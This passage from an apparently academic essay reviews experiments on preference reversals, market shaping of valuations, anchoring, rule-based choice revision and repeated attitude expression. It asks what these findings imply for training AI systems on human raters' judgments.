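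If choosing and pricing are equivalent ways to ask which bet a person prefers, but they yield opposite rankings, at least one of the answers is not a plain report of the person's values. Slovic goes further and takes the reversals as support for the view that people construct their preferences, at least for complex or unfamiliar options. He thinks people have no master list of preferences to consult in those cases. He quotes Tversky and Thaler's comparison with a baseball umpire who says of balls and strikes that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

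Conflicting answers show that at least one of them failed to reflect the person's values, but they do not show that the person had no underlying values. Slovic's step to that further conclusion is plausible because subjects seem to use different methods when they choose and when they price, and some of them stand by both results.

After the real-play experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so when the experimenter explained how someone could exploit the inconsistency, and two refused to change anything. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, a student has chosen the safe bet three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein, the interviewer, sells the student the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet,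 which the student prefers, and buys that back for 401. The student is now 149 points poorer, owns neither bet and could repeat the same trades. The student admits that the pattern "ain't so good" and considers changing something, but says that a price below 400 for the long shot would be untrue and that playing it would be less enjoyable. At the end of the interview, the student still prefers the safe bet.

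The student may have had two incompatible preferences, or one stable preference for the safe bet and a poor method of pricing. The second reading is the best reply to Slovic, and he and Lichtenstein, who discovered the effect, once used similar language. In their casino report, they wrote of strategies that "do an injustice to" a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that such a system exists.

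Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this reply into a testable theory. On their account, people have stable preferences but find some comparisons hard. A 19 percent chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with cash, so people are unsure how to price it and drift toward the middle of the possible range, $0 to $23.50. A 94 percent chance of $4.75 is almost cash already, so people price it close to its true value to them. If so, valuing the bets in a different unit should make the safe bet the harder one to value. Shubatt and Yang asked some of their 151 subjects to value each bet as a chance of winning $24 instead of a sum of money. These subjects valued the safe bets more highly on average, which matches the choices people make between the bets, and the overall reversal disappeared. Subjects also reported more uncertainty about long shots than about safe bets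 when pricing in dollars, and less when answering in probabilities.

This is good evidence that the response scale causes the reversal. It is weaker evidence for a stable underlying preference, because scale compatibility predicts the same result. People who answer in probabilities should give more weight to probability, which favors the safe bet. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, the probability answers are also distorted, in the opposite direction, so the fact that they agree with the choices does not confirm the choices. The theory can treat direct choices as a guide to the real preference because it assumes they are noisy but unbiased. The highway experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

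Random errors could also make stable preferences appear to reverse, even without any bias. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the long shot, and people make many careless errors when choosing but few when pricing. Nearly half will choose the safe bet, but hardly anyone will price it higher, which will look like a systematic reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea, in which everyone has the same chance of error however strong the preference. If p is the share of people who truly prefer the safe bet, this version could fit their results only if p × (1 − p) were between 0.27 and 0.32, which is impossible because that product can never exceed 0.25.

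In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) allow errors to become more likely as people get closer to indifference, and random error then explains the reversals much better. Under their strictest assumptions, stable preferences require only that the safe bet win a majority by both choice and price or by neither. Of 323 published experiments, 45 percent broke this rule, but only 20 percent did so by a statistically significant margin. The first experiment from 1971 barely breaks it, since 51 percent of choices and 12 percent of price comparisons favored the safe bet. However, two-thirds of the students in that experiment never described a preference as slight, which counts against the explanation because people choosing almost at random should have done so often. The results for delayed payments don't fit the strict rule either,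 since about three-quarters of subjects favored one option by choice and the other by price.

Comparing overall shares is also a weak test. O'Donoghue and colleagues had richer data on other gambles, in which the same people both chose and priced, and divided them into 84 groups. By also assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80 percent of the groups. Choices were more cautious than prices in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the rest, depending partly on the kind of gamble. A rejection could also mean that the distributions were not normal.

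So stable values remain possible, and error is enough to explain many of the published reversals. People's answers are also far from arbitrary, since choices and prices agreed in more than half the cases in each of the 1971 experiments. But we can't tell from the data which method is distorted when the two conflict. Every argument for trusting the choices assumes something about choosing that the experiments did not test. Even if Slovic is right that people construct these preferences, they may do so rationally.

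### Training picks one of the rankings

Someone who trains an AI system on such answers has to choose which question to ask, and that choice can matter more than the size of the data set. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the students' choices in the first 1971 experiment gives the safe bet and the long shot nearly equal rewards, but fitting it to the rankings implied by the students' prices puts the long shot two points ahead. An AI system trained on the prices would gamble on long shots for people who chose them only half the time when asked directly.

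Raters of chatbot responses can contradict themselves in a similar way. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares scores for individual responses with direct comparisons between them, and finds that the two methods sometimes favor different responses, whether the rater is a person or an AI model. The scores were closer together in these cases than when the methods agreed, so some of the conflict may come from errors on close calls rather than a systematic effect like the one in the gambles.

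If a developer teaches raters to judge gambles by price and their rankings flip, the raters may still want money exactly as they did before. The separation claim would then be true, but it would not justify treating the new answers as a clearer expression of the same values, because there was as much reason to think the old answers expressed them. The developer has selected one of two conflicting rankings, and the AI system will learn that one. The partial-return lesson in the delivery game had a similar effect.

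Reversals also complicate the most direct check on the separation claim, which is to ask trained people for the same preference in another way. Untrained people also price long shots highly but choose safe bets, so seeing this pattern in trained people doesn't show that the training left their values alone. Comparing the choices of trained and untrained people is more informative. If the training makes people choose more long shots, it has affected more than the pricing it taught, and it could have done so by changing their values or by giving them a habit of thinking about prizes.

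## Repeated auctions with uninformative prices

If people price long shots badly, they might improve with practice. Under Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, people should make fewer mistakes as they repeat an unfamiliar task, see the results and lose money through careless answers, until their choices reflect their true preferences.

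According to the rival shaping hypothesis, feedback pulls people's valuations toward whatever price they see. Someone who hears that concert tickets are selling for £80 may start to want £80 for their own, although they would enjoy the concert no more than before. This can be sensible outside the laboratory, because the price shows how much the ticket could sell for. To rule out this explanation, experimenters use things people cannot resell, such as a lottery that exists only in the laboratory.

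### Why both hypotheses predict a move toward the price

Economists usually test Plott's idea through market discipline, people's tendency to correct mistakes that have left them worse off. Suppose a lottery is worth £4 to its owner. In each round of an auction, the owner names an asking price and sells if the market price is higher.

| Asking price | Market price | Result | Market discipline predicts | Shaping predicts |
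|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | £5 | Misses a £1 gain | Ask for less | Ask for less |
| £2 | £3 | Sells at a £1 loss | Ask for more | Ask for more |
| £5 | £8 | Sells at a £4 gain | No change | Ask for more |
| £3 | £2 | Keeps the lottery, rightly | No change | Ask for less |

When a mistake costs the owner money, the market price lies between the asking price and the true value. Correcting the mistake therefore moves the asking price toward the market price, as shaping would. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the mistake costs the owner nothing.

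Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, designed an experiment to produce such harmless mistakes. Their 204 students owned lotteries and said which prices on a list they would accept. The highest price a student refused counted as the asking price. The median asking price in each group of five or seven became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less sold at that price. Each session had three auctions of eight rounds, and one randomly drawn round determined the students' earnings. Students played out any lottery they had kept only at the end, so they could not learn from winning or losing during the auctions.

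In one auction, the lottery paid £50 with a probability of 5 percent and £1 otherwise, or £3.45 on average. Before the first round, the students predicted the market price in another group by choosing from five ranges. Half saw a list that began with "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle. The other half saw a list that began with £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle. The median prediction was £12.25 from the high list and £4.05 from the low one. The students who saw the high list also asked for more themselves, with a median asking price of £10.05, compared with £5.40 for the others. Nobody had yet seen a market price, so market discipline could not have caused the difference.

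### Turning market discipline off and on

The other two auctions used prices that came from the market. Isoni and colleagues put owners of three different lotteries in the same market without telling them it was mixed. The cheap lottery paid £2 or £9 and averaged £3.40, the expensive one paid £7 or £14 and averaged £12.60, and the third paid £7 or £9. Nobody could ask for less than their lottery's smaller prize or more than its larger one. These limits, together with the number of owners of each lottery, kept the market price between £7 and £9.

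Owners of the cheap lottery therefore nearly always sold at an excellent price, and owners of the expensive one nearly always kept it. Over the first seven rounds, 93 percent of the cheap lottery's owners sold at least six times and 97 percent of the expensive lottery's owners sold at most once, so few of them had a costly mistake to correct.

Their asking prices still moved toward the market price. The median for the cheap lottery rose from £4.40 to £6.45 over eight rounds, but fell from £4.00 to £3.70 in control markets where everybody owned that lottery. The average for the expensive lottery fell from £10.91 to about £10, but hardly changed in its control markets.

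The researchers then restored market discipline by grouping five owners of the same lottery for another eight rounds. The market price now fell in the middle of the owners' own asking prices, so anyone who asked for too much could miss a good sale. If the students were discovering true preferences, market prices should have ended up the same as in the control markets. Prices moved closer to those in the control markets but did not reach them.

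| Lottery | Groups compared | Average market price, round 1 | Average market price, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 or £50 | High list / low list | £10.19 / £6.90 | £6.33 / £4.38 |
| £2 or £9 | After high prices / control | £5.53 / £4.15 | £4.42 / £3.68 |
| £7 or £14 | After low prices / control | £10.55 / £11.46 | £10.33 / £10.93 |

Each gap shrank by between a third and a half over the eight rounds. The remaining gaps are statistically significant, but the evidence for the second and third is weak. Isoni and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither gap would be significant at the usual 5 percent level in a two-tailed test. The evidence for the first gap is stronger. The students saw the high or low list again just before round 8, but prices already differed significantly in round 7.

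More rounds might have closed the gaps. Isoni and colleagues fitted curves to the prices to estimate where they would settle, and the curves for the two lists levelled off at £6.35 and £4.75. That difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Another objection is that people could reasonably have mistaken the price for information about what the lottery was worth to them. The owners of the cheap lottery did not know that others in the market owned better ones. Someone who was unsure how to value the gamble might have seen a price of almost £8 and concluded that the other students had noticed something.

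Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying but imprecise preferences. Completely malleable preferences would not explain why the owners of the cheap lottery lowered their asking prices as soon as they joined a new group, before they saw any new price. They suggest that each person knows only a range for what a lottery is worth. If someone is sure that it is worth between £3.50 and £5, selling it for £3 is clearly a mistake, and so is missing a sale at £6. Within that range, nothing that happens in the auction can show the person to be wrong, so an irrelevant price can have a lasting influence.

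This explanation is compatible with the separation claim, because the prices may have changed which figure people named without changing the range. But it doesn't support the stronger idea that practice brought out a more exact preference, since it implies that no such preference existed.

### What practice corrected and what it left alone

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Many experiments have found that this gap shrinks when people trade repeatedly. Discovery would explain this, but so could the auction rules, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. In many of these experiments, the second-highest bid set the price for buyers and the second-lowest asking price set it for sellers. Buyers therefore saw high prices and sellers saw low ones, so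 shaping alone would close the gap.

Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler that used repeated ten-person auctions of coffee mugs. Repetition brought buying and selling prices closer together when the second-ranked offer set the price, but drove them apart when the ninth-ranked offer did. Participants had the same kind of practice with the same kind of mug under both rules, so discovery of a true value cannot easily explain both results.

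Loomes and colleagues avoided this bias by using median prices. Their 175 students bought and sold a long shot, which paid £18 with a probability of 19 percent, and a safe bet, which paid £4 with a probability of 81 percent. Each auction had six rounds. At the end, the students chose between the two bets, so the researchers could also count preference reversals, in which someone chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot.

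| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Selling price minus buying price, safe bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students who reversed, by selling price | 49 | 42 |
| Students with the opposite reversal, by selling price | 10 | 19 |
| Students who reversed, by buying price | 39 | 41 |
| Students with the opposite reversal, by buying price | 10 | 12 |

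The first two rows are averages for the traders whose answers set the market price. By round 6, neither gap differed significantly from zero. The total number of reversals rose slightly whichever kind of price was used to count them.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. Some people ask for too much out of a habit of bargaining, and an auction can teach them that this only loses sales. Reversals seem to come from how people work out a price, which can stay the same even when they understand the auction perfectly.

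The market-level results are more favorable to Plott. Market discipline should correct the market price, but it need not correct traders whose answers are far from that price. In 10 of the 33 groups, most students chose the safe bet even though the long shot had a higher selling price in round 1. By round 6, this was true of only three groups. With buying prices, however, the number rose from five to eight. Loomes and colleagues consider all these counts too small for useful tests.

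Harsh penalties remove preference reversals, even on new gambles. In the experiments that Loomes and colleagues review, people who lost money through inconsistency became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. They could also have stopped the losses by choosing the long shots, so the penalty encouraged consistency without showing whether their choices or their prices had been wrong.

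### Prices from a social security number

In all these auctions, the misleading number was a price or a prediction of one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used numbers unrelated to the goods. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students' answers were consistent with each other, in that more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

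Ariely and colleagues then tested an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before naming the payment they would require to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students first considered an amount taken from their social security number. Those with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. The students later ranked the noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off. The number had no detectable effect on this ranking.

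This is one of the better pieces of evidence for separating expression from values, because the researchers asked in a second way and found no change. It is not conclusive, because a ranking of eleven annoyances is a coarse measure. A student could have come to dislike the noise somewhat more and still ranked a blood test as worse. Arbitrary numbers also influenced people's answers in another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, which involved no money and had people trade one unpleasant experience against another.

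Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. In the original, people who first considered 50 cents demanded 50 percent more than those who first considered 10 cents. In Bologna the difference was 29 percent and not statistically significant. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson objected in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), that the new data were too noisy to rule out an effect even larger than the original. Nearly half the Bologna students' answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down.

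Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early experiments and weaker for random numbers. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a wider review that also covers judgments of fact, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the number is random or people have incentives. So the keyboard result is probably not typical. People are more likely to follow a number that seems relevant, such as a market price.

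Experience may also protect people from being influenced by irrelevant numbers. In *Anchors Away*, Alevy, Landry and List (2008) tested whether people's social security numbers affected the prices they gave at sports card shows. They found little sign of an effect on professional dealers' prices for either a pack of cards or a jar of peanuts. Among ordinary visitors, the number had little apparent effect on prices for the cards, and the evidence of an effect on prices for the peanuts was marginal. This fits Plott's hypothesis, but a dealer may price a pack of cards at what it would sell for, which can stay the same whatever the dealer personally thinks of the cards.

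### Growing agreement on different answers

Ariely and colleagues also auctioned the noise in eight groups, some of which had first considered 10 cents and others $1. Over nine rounds, bids generally converged within each group, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge with each other.

Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, found the same pattern even though his anchor, an arbitrary price in an opening question, had no significant effect. He paid students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink, after they had all tasted a sample. He randomly assigned the 200 students to 32 markets.

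In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in asking prices. Chance would produce about 16 percent, so the markets began essentially alike. By the sixth round, the figure was 57 percent, as asking prices converged within each market and differed more between markets. If students had been discovering how much they disliked vinegar, the markets should have stayed alike, since chance had given each a similar mix of tastes. Some students may have been following the group rather than the market price, because Tufano wrote everyone's asking prices on a blackboard, but they still wouldn't have been discovering their own tastes.

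An observer of only one of these markets would have seen answers become steadier and closer together, and might have mistaken this for growing accuracy. Developers who train raters in a single group are in the same position. They would learn more about what the raters themselves prefer by training several groups separately, with different examples and feedback, and checking whether the groups reach the same answers.

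## People who revise choices that break a rule they accept

The traders in these auctions learned what prices other people were asking, but nobody gave them a reason to ask the same. Instruction seems more legitimate when the learner already accepts the rule behind it. Someone who believes in tipping 15 percent and miscalculates a tip can correct it without changing any belief about tipping. If training raters is like correcting that mistake, the separation claim is true, and the training also brings people's answers closer to their values.

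Decision theorists have been testing this idea for half a century, often with a rule called the independence axiom.

### The independence axiom

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave students these two choices, among many others:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $10 for certain | 80% chance of $13.50 |
| Choice 2 | 25% chance of $10 | 20% chance of $13.50 |

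It is tempting to take the certain $10 in choice 1 and the chance of $13.50 in choice 2. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they break the axiom. It requires anyone who prefers gamble p to gamble q to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble r:

$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda p + (1-\lambda)r \succ \lambda q + (1-\lambda)r$$

Choice 2 is choice 1 mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing, so λ is ¼ and r is $0. Suppose a spinner gives people nothing three times out of four and otherwise lets them make choice 1. Someone who would take the certain $10 if they reached choice 1 has no obvious reason to commit to the riskier option before the spin.

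The same point follows from arithmetic. Let u(x) be the worth of $x to the person, with u(0) = 0. Taking the certain $10 implies u(10) > 0.8 × u(13.50). Taking the riskier option in choice 2 implies 0.25 × u(10) < 0.2 × u(13.50). Multiplying both sides by four gives u(10) < 0.8 × u(13.50), so no values of u(10) and u(13.50) satisfy both conditions.

There is also a case for breaking the axiom. A person who gambles and loses in choice 1 has given up a guaranteed $10 and may regret it badly, whereas a person who gambles and loses in choice 2 would probably have won nothing anyway. The economist Maurice Allais devised problems of this kind in the early 1950s, and Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant them as an argument about how a rational person chooses. Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice relies on a closely related rule, broke that rule when Allais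 tested him. Savage thought it over, changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

### Arguments for and against

Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people problems like Allais's in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). After answering, the subjects read an argument for the opposite answer and chose again. Few revised their choices. However, the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to settle much.

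Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the test with real money and a much larger group. As Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, this method gives people arguments against their own earlier choices in a specific problem, so those who had followed the rule read the case for breaking it. According to an earlier version of the paper, people's choices broke the rule systematically after they read the arguments, but not before.

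This is a problem for the view that reflection recovers people's values. If people had already held the rule firmly, an argument for breaking it should have had little effect. They may instead have had no settled view and formed one from whichever argument they read.

### Accepting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people about the rules. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw diagrams in which colored circles could stand for any gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it applied automatically to a later choice or to make that choice themselves. One decision from the experiment determined each subject's earnings, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

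Besides independence, there were five standard rules:

- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two disappears.
- Transitivity: preferences should not run in a circle.
- Consistency: the same question should get the same answer twice.
- Dominance: if one gamble offers a better chance of beating any given amount, choose it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with another shared outcome should not change the choice.

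The researchers also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires preferences to run in a circle. Six meaningless rules helped disguise the pairs.

Subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, many designed to tempt people into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. Both the original and the revised answers could count for payment.

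| Rule | Accepted rule | Accepted opposite | Changed choices to fit | Gave up rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

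The first two columns of figures are shares of subjects, and the other three are shares of the conflicts over each standard rule. Across all six rules, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that subjects changed to fit the rule as mistakes.

The average conceals large differences. On the pair of choices in the worked example, 37 subjects broke the independence axiom after accepting it. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, 11 of them changed their choices to fit the axiom, 4 gave it up, 21 did nothing and 1 made a change that still broke it. So only a minority responded as Savage did, even though they had all accepted the axiom less than an hour earlier.

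Some subjects may have left conflicts alone because they were tired, not because they stood by both the rule and the choice that broke it. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, subjects left 33 percent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at the last. In the main version, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. But 46 percent of subjects would have given up a dollar to have their revised choices count for at least one rule, which suggests that they cared about getting those choices right.

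Accepting a rule did not help people follow it unaided. Subjects broke rules 30 percent of the time when they had accepted them and 24 percent of the time when they had declined them, a difference that could be due to chance. This could mean that people need help to follow the rules they accept, or that they accepted the rules without much thought.

### What the opposite rules reveal

On average, only 11 percent of subjects accepted the opposite rules, compared with about 85 percent for the standard rules. If subjects had accepted rules to please the researchers or save effort, they should have accepted the opposite rules too. When subjects found that their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 20 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 35 percent.

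People who accept absurd rules may differ from everyone else, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also looked at subjects who had accepted both a standard rule and its opposite. These subjects changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40 percent of conflicts but to fit the opposite rule in only 19 percent, a difference that mere compliance cannot explain.

The evidence is much weaker for independence, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on this axiom with 500 people; 75 percent accepted it and 25 percent accepted its opposite. Subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent as well. Those who accepted the opposite tended to understand the task less well. Even so, revising toward independence is poor evidence that people valued it if they revise toward an absurd rule just as often.

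Subjects who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they gave it up. Those who scored above average did both about equally often. If revising toward the axiom were mainly a sign of seeing its implications clearly, the higher scorers should have done it more often.

In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine rechecked Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and repeated the experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the standard rules, and found that people regard violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes. They found no such evidence for independence or the other three rules. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out.

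Their conclusion about consistency is surprising because subjects in the original experiment changed their choices in 79 percent of those conflicts. This may be because the original data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency, too few for a useful comparison.

### Counting people who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues object that absurd rules may also make ordinary ones look better than they would alone, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw nothing that might have given them a reason to break the rules. They therefore ran a version without the absurd rules, called the remaining rules "choice assistants" and let everyone revise, including people who had declined a rule. They tested four rules, leaving out independence. Their consistency rule was also stricter, because it required people to treat gambles alike if they offered the same prizes with the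 same probabilities, even when different random numbers produced the prizes.

One of their choice problems shows why a person might break even the dominance rule on purpose. Two gambles each offered a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first gave a 62 percent chance of at least €9, compared with 58 percent for the second. The dominance rule therefore favors the first. But a single random number decided both gambles, and for 20 of the 100 numbers the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid €30 has a reason to choose the second.

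Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases met either definition, and 70 percent of those were intentional.

| Rule | Accepted at the start | Intentional share, all subjects | Intentional share, subjects who accepted at the start |
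|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is therefore about which people to count. Their narrower group is the right one for testing whether instruction helps people follow a rule they accept, since someone who rejects a rule isn't making a mistake by their own standards when they break it. But a developer who teaches a rule to every rater also teaches it to those who would have rejected it.

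People also seem to want help following transitivity in the American data, but much less so in the German data, while the reverse is true for dominance. The choice of problems probably explains part of this difference. Herweg and colleagues presented the same gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, without showing how the outcomes matched up. None of them broke the dominance rule, whereas 52 percent of people in the main experiment had done so at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck had used gambles for which a plain list can make the worse option look better.

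Both teams found that accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Branch independence was the least accepted rule in both experiments, though far more so in Germany. Herweg and colleagues did not include opposite rules, so they cannot tell how many of their subjects' revisions were mere compliance.

### From "revised" to "mistaken"

The case that revision recovers a value people already held is strongest for the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Subjects had accepted the rule with money at stake before they saw any conflict, and they were free to drop it afterward. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 49 of 63 conflicts and gave up the rule without changing their choices in only one, so few people seem to have wanted their original choices.

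Even this does not show that they held the rule before the experiment. The session lasted about an hour, and many subjects may not have thought about such a rule until they saw the diagrams. They could have found it attractive then and wanted to live up to it. Asking subjects about the rule before they choose shows only that they accepted it before they revised their choices. A stricter test would compare these subjects with people who had never seen the rules, and bring everyone back later to choose between new gambles.

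Deference is also hard to exclude, because the opposite rules detect subjects who will go along with anything but not those who go along with whatever looks like the correct answer. Real payments discourage this only slightly. In the worked example, the options differ in average payment by 80 cents in choice 1 and 20 cents in choice 2, and each choice had only a small chance of counting. The best evidence against deference comes from Slovic and Tversky, whose subjects mostly stood by their choices after reading a direct argument against them.

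Calling a revised choice a mistake also assumes that the rule has more authority than the choice. A student who takes the certain $10 wants to avoid losing money they could have had for sure, and may also want to follow the independence axiom. Whichever desire the student acts on, they may still care about both, unless people have an inner rational agent whose verdict settles what they value, which some philosophers dispute.

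## Stating the same opinion many times

Repeating an answer may change what people say even though, unlike learning a rule, it gives them no new reason to answer differently. A rater who has called two hundred long-winded replies unhelpful might call the next one unhelpful faster, more confidently or more harshly. If repetition also made the rater value brevity more, labeling could change people's values even when nobody had taught them how to label.

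Psychologists have studied this using attitudes, which are evaluations of something on a range from negative to positive. An attitude toward nuclear power is closer to a value than a single label is, but experimenters still know about it only from people's answers.

### Faster answers

Psychologists call the ease with which an attitude comes to mind its accessibility. Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people state their attitudes toward various issues zero, one, three or six times, then timed their answers to a further question about each issue. People answered faster when they had already stated their attitude toward an issue, and most of the gain in speed came from the first few repetitions.

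Powell and Fazio reported no change in how extreme people's ratings were. This fits the separation claim, because practice seems to have sped up people's answers without altering their attitudes. But Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, doubted that the test could have detected a change. Powell and Fazio had tested speed by comparing each person's answers on different issues, but tested extremity by comparing different people, which is much less sensitive. Their subjects had also given every answer on a numbered scale, so they may have remembered roughly which number they circled and circled it again. Such memories can last beyond one session, as Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) found in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, where some members of a German survey panel remembered their answers from a previous wave.

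### Two words or nine points

Downing and colleagues therefore varied the form of the earlier answers. Their 150 students judged 15 issues, such as abortion rights, acid rain and capital punishment. On the first questionnaire, half the students rated issues on nine-point scales, and the other half only circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". The words changed each time an issue came up. On the second questionnaire, everyone rated their support on a 29-point scale. By the end, each student had judged some issues not at all and others once, twice, four or six times.

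Extremity is how far the final rating is from the middle of the scale, in either direction. The table shows whether extremity rose with the number of earlier answers. F compares the trend with the variation between students, and p is the chance of a trend at least this strong if repetition had no effect.

| Form of the earlier answers | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | F(1, 74) = 5.62 | .02 |
| Nine points | F(1, 74) = 0.02 | Not significant |
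| All students together | F(1, 148) = 2.43 | .12 |
| Difference between the two forms | F(1, 148) = 3.07 | .08 |

Students' ratings became more extreme after they repeatedly gave two-word answers, but not after they repeatedly gave nine-point answers. However, the conclusion that the form of the answer matters depends on the result in the last row, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Both groups answered faster about issues they had judged more often, and 94 percent of a student's answers on an issue took the same side.

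Circling one of two words is like choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Both show which way a person leans but not how strongly, and both can force people to take a side. But the students judged the same few issues repeatedly, while a rater who works through new replies repeats only the criterion, such as helpfulness. The experiment did not test whether applying a criterion many times makes people give it more weight. The students also judged one issue at a time rather than comparing two.

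A program that learns from paired choices is not usually given a final rating like the students' either. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose. If raters see a pair again and repeat their earlier answer from memory, the program will overestimate the strength of their preference, even if repetition has not affected their values.

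### Opinions aloud and colors from memory

Forcing people to take sides could explain the result without any effect of repetition on existing opinions. Students who had no view on acid rain had to circle a word, and they may have stuck to that side when a neutral answer became possible. (Even a single choice between equally good options may change how people rate them, but that is a separate effect.)

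Downing and colleagues tested this explanation by having 61 other students say aloud how they felt about each issue when it appeared on a screen. The researchers told them that having no strong feeling was fine. Average extremity, which could be at most 14 on the 29-point scale, was 7.98 for issues the students had not discussed, 7.78 after one statement, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five. The trend was significant (p = .015) and became stronger when the researchers allowed for how extreme each student's first statement had been. The spoken opinions also seemed to become more extreme and less detailed, though neither trend quite reached significance.

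The third experiment used colors instead of opinions. Fifty-five students learned the colors of 27 Chinese characters. Each character always appeared in the same shade between pure red and pure blue. The students saw each character three, five or eight times and named its color every time, either by choosing "red" or "blue" or by using their own words. They then saw the characters in black and rated the colors they remembered on a nine-point scale. They gave more extreme ratings to characters they had seen more often, whichever way they had named the colors.

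The students presumably didn't care whether a character was red or purple, so repetition can make judgments more extreme without affecting anyone's values. Downing and colleagues suggest that practice links the character to a word such as "red", which also marks one end of the rating scale. People who speak freely may drop qualifications as they repeat themselves, then rate the issue to match the simpler statement. The researchers do not insist that opinions work the same way as remembered colors.

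### Repeating an opinion to other people

Raters may also discuss their judgments, especially while learning to apply guidelines. Psychologists have long known that discussion among people who already agree tends to make their opinions more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, asked how much of this effect comes from speaking and how much from listening.

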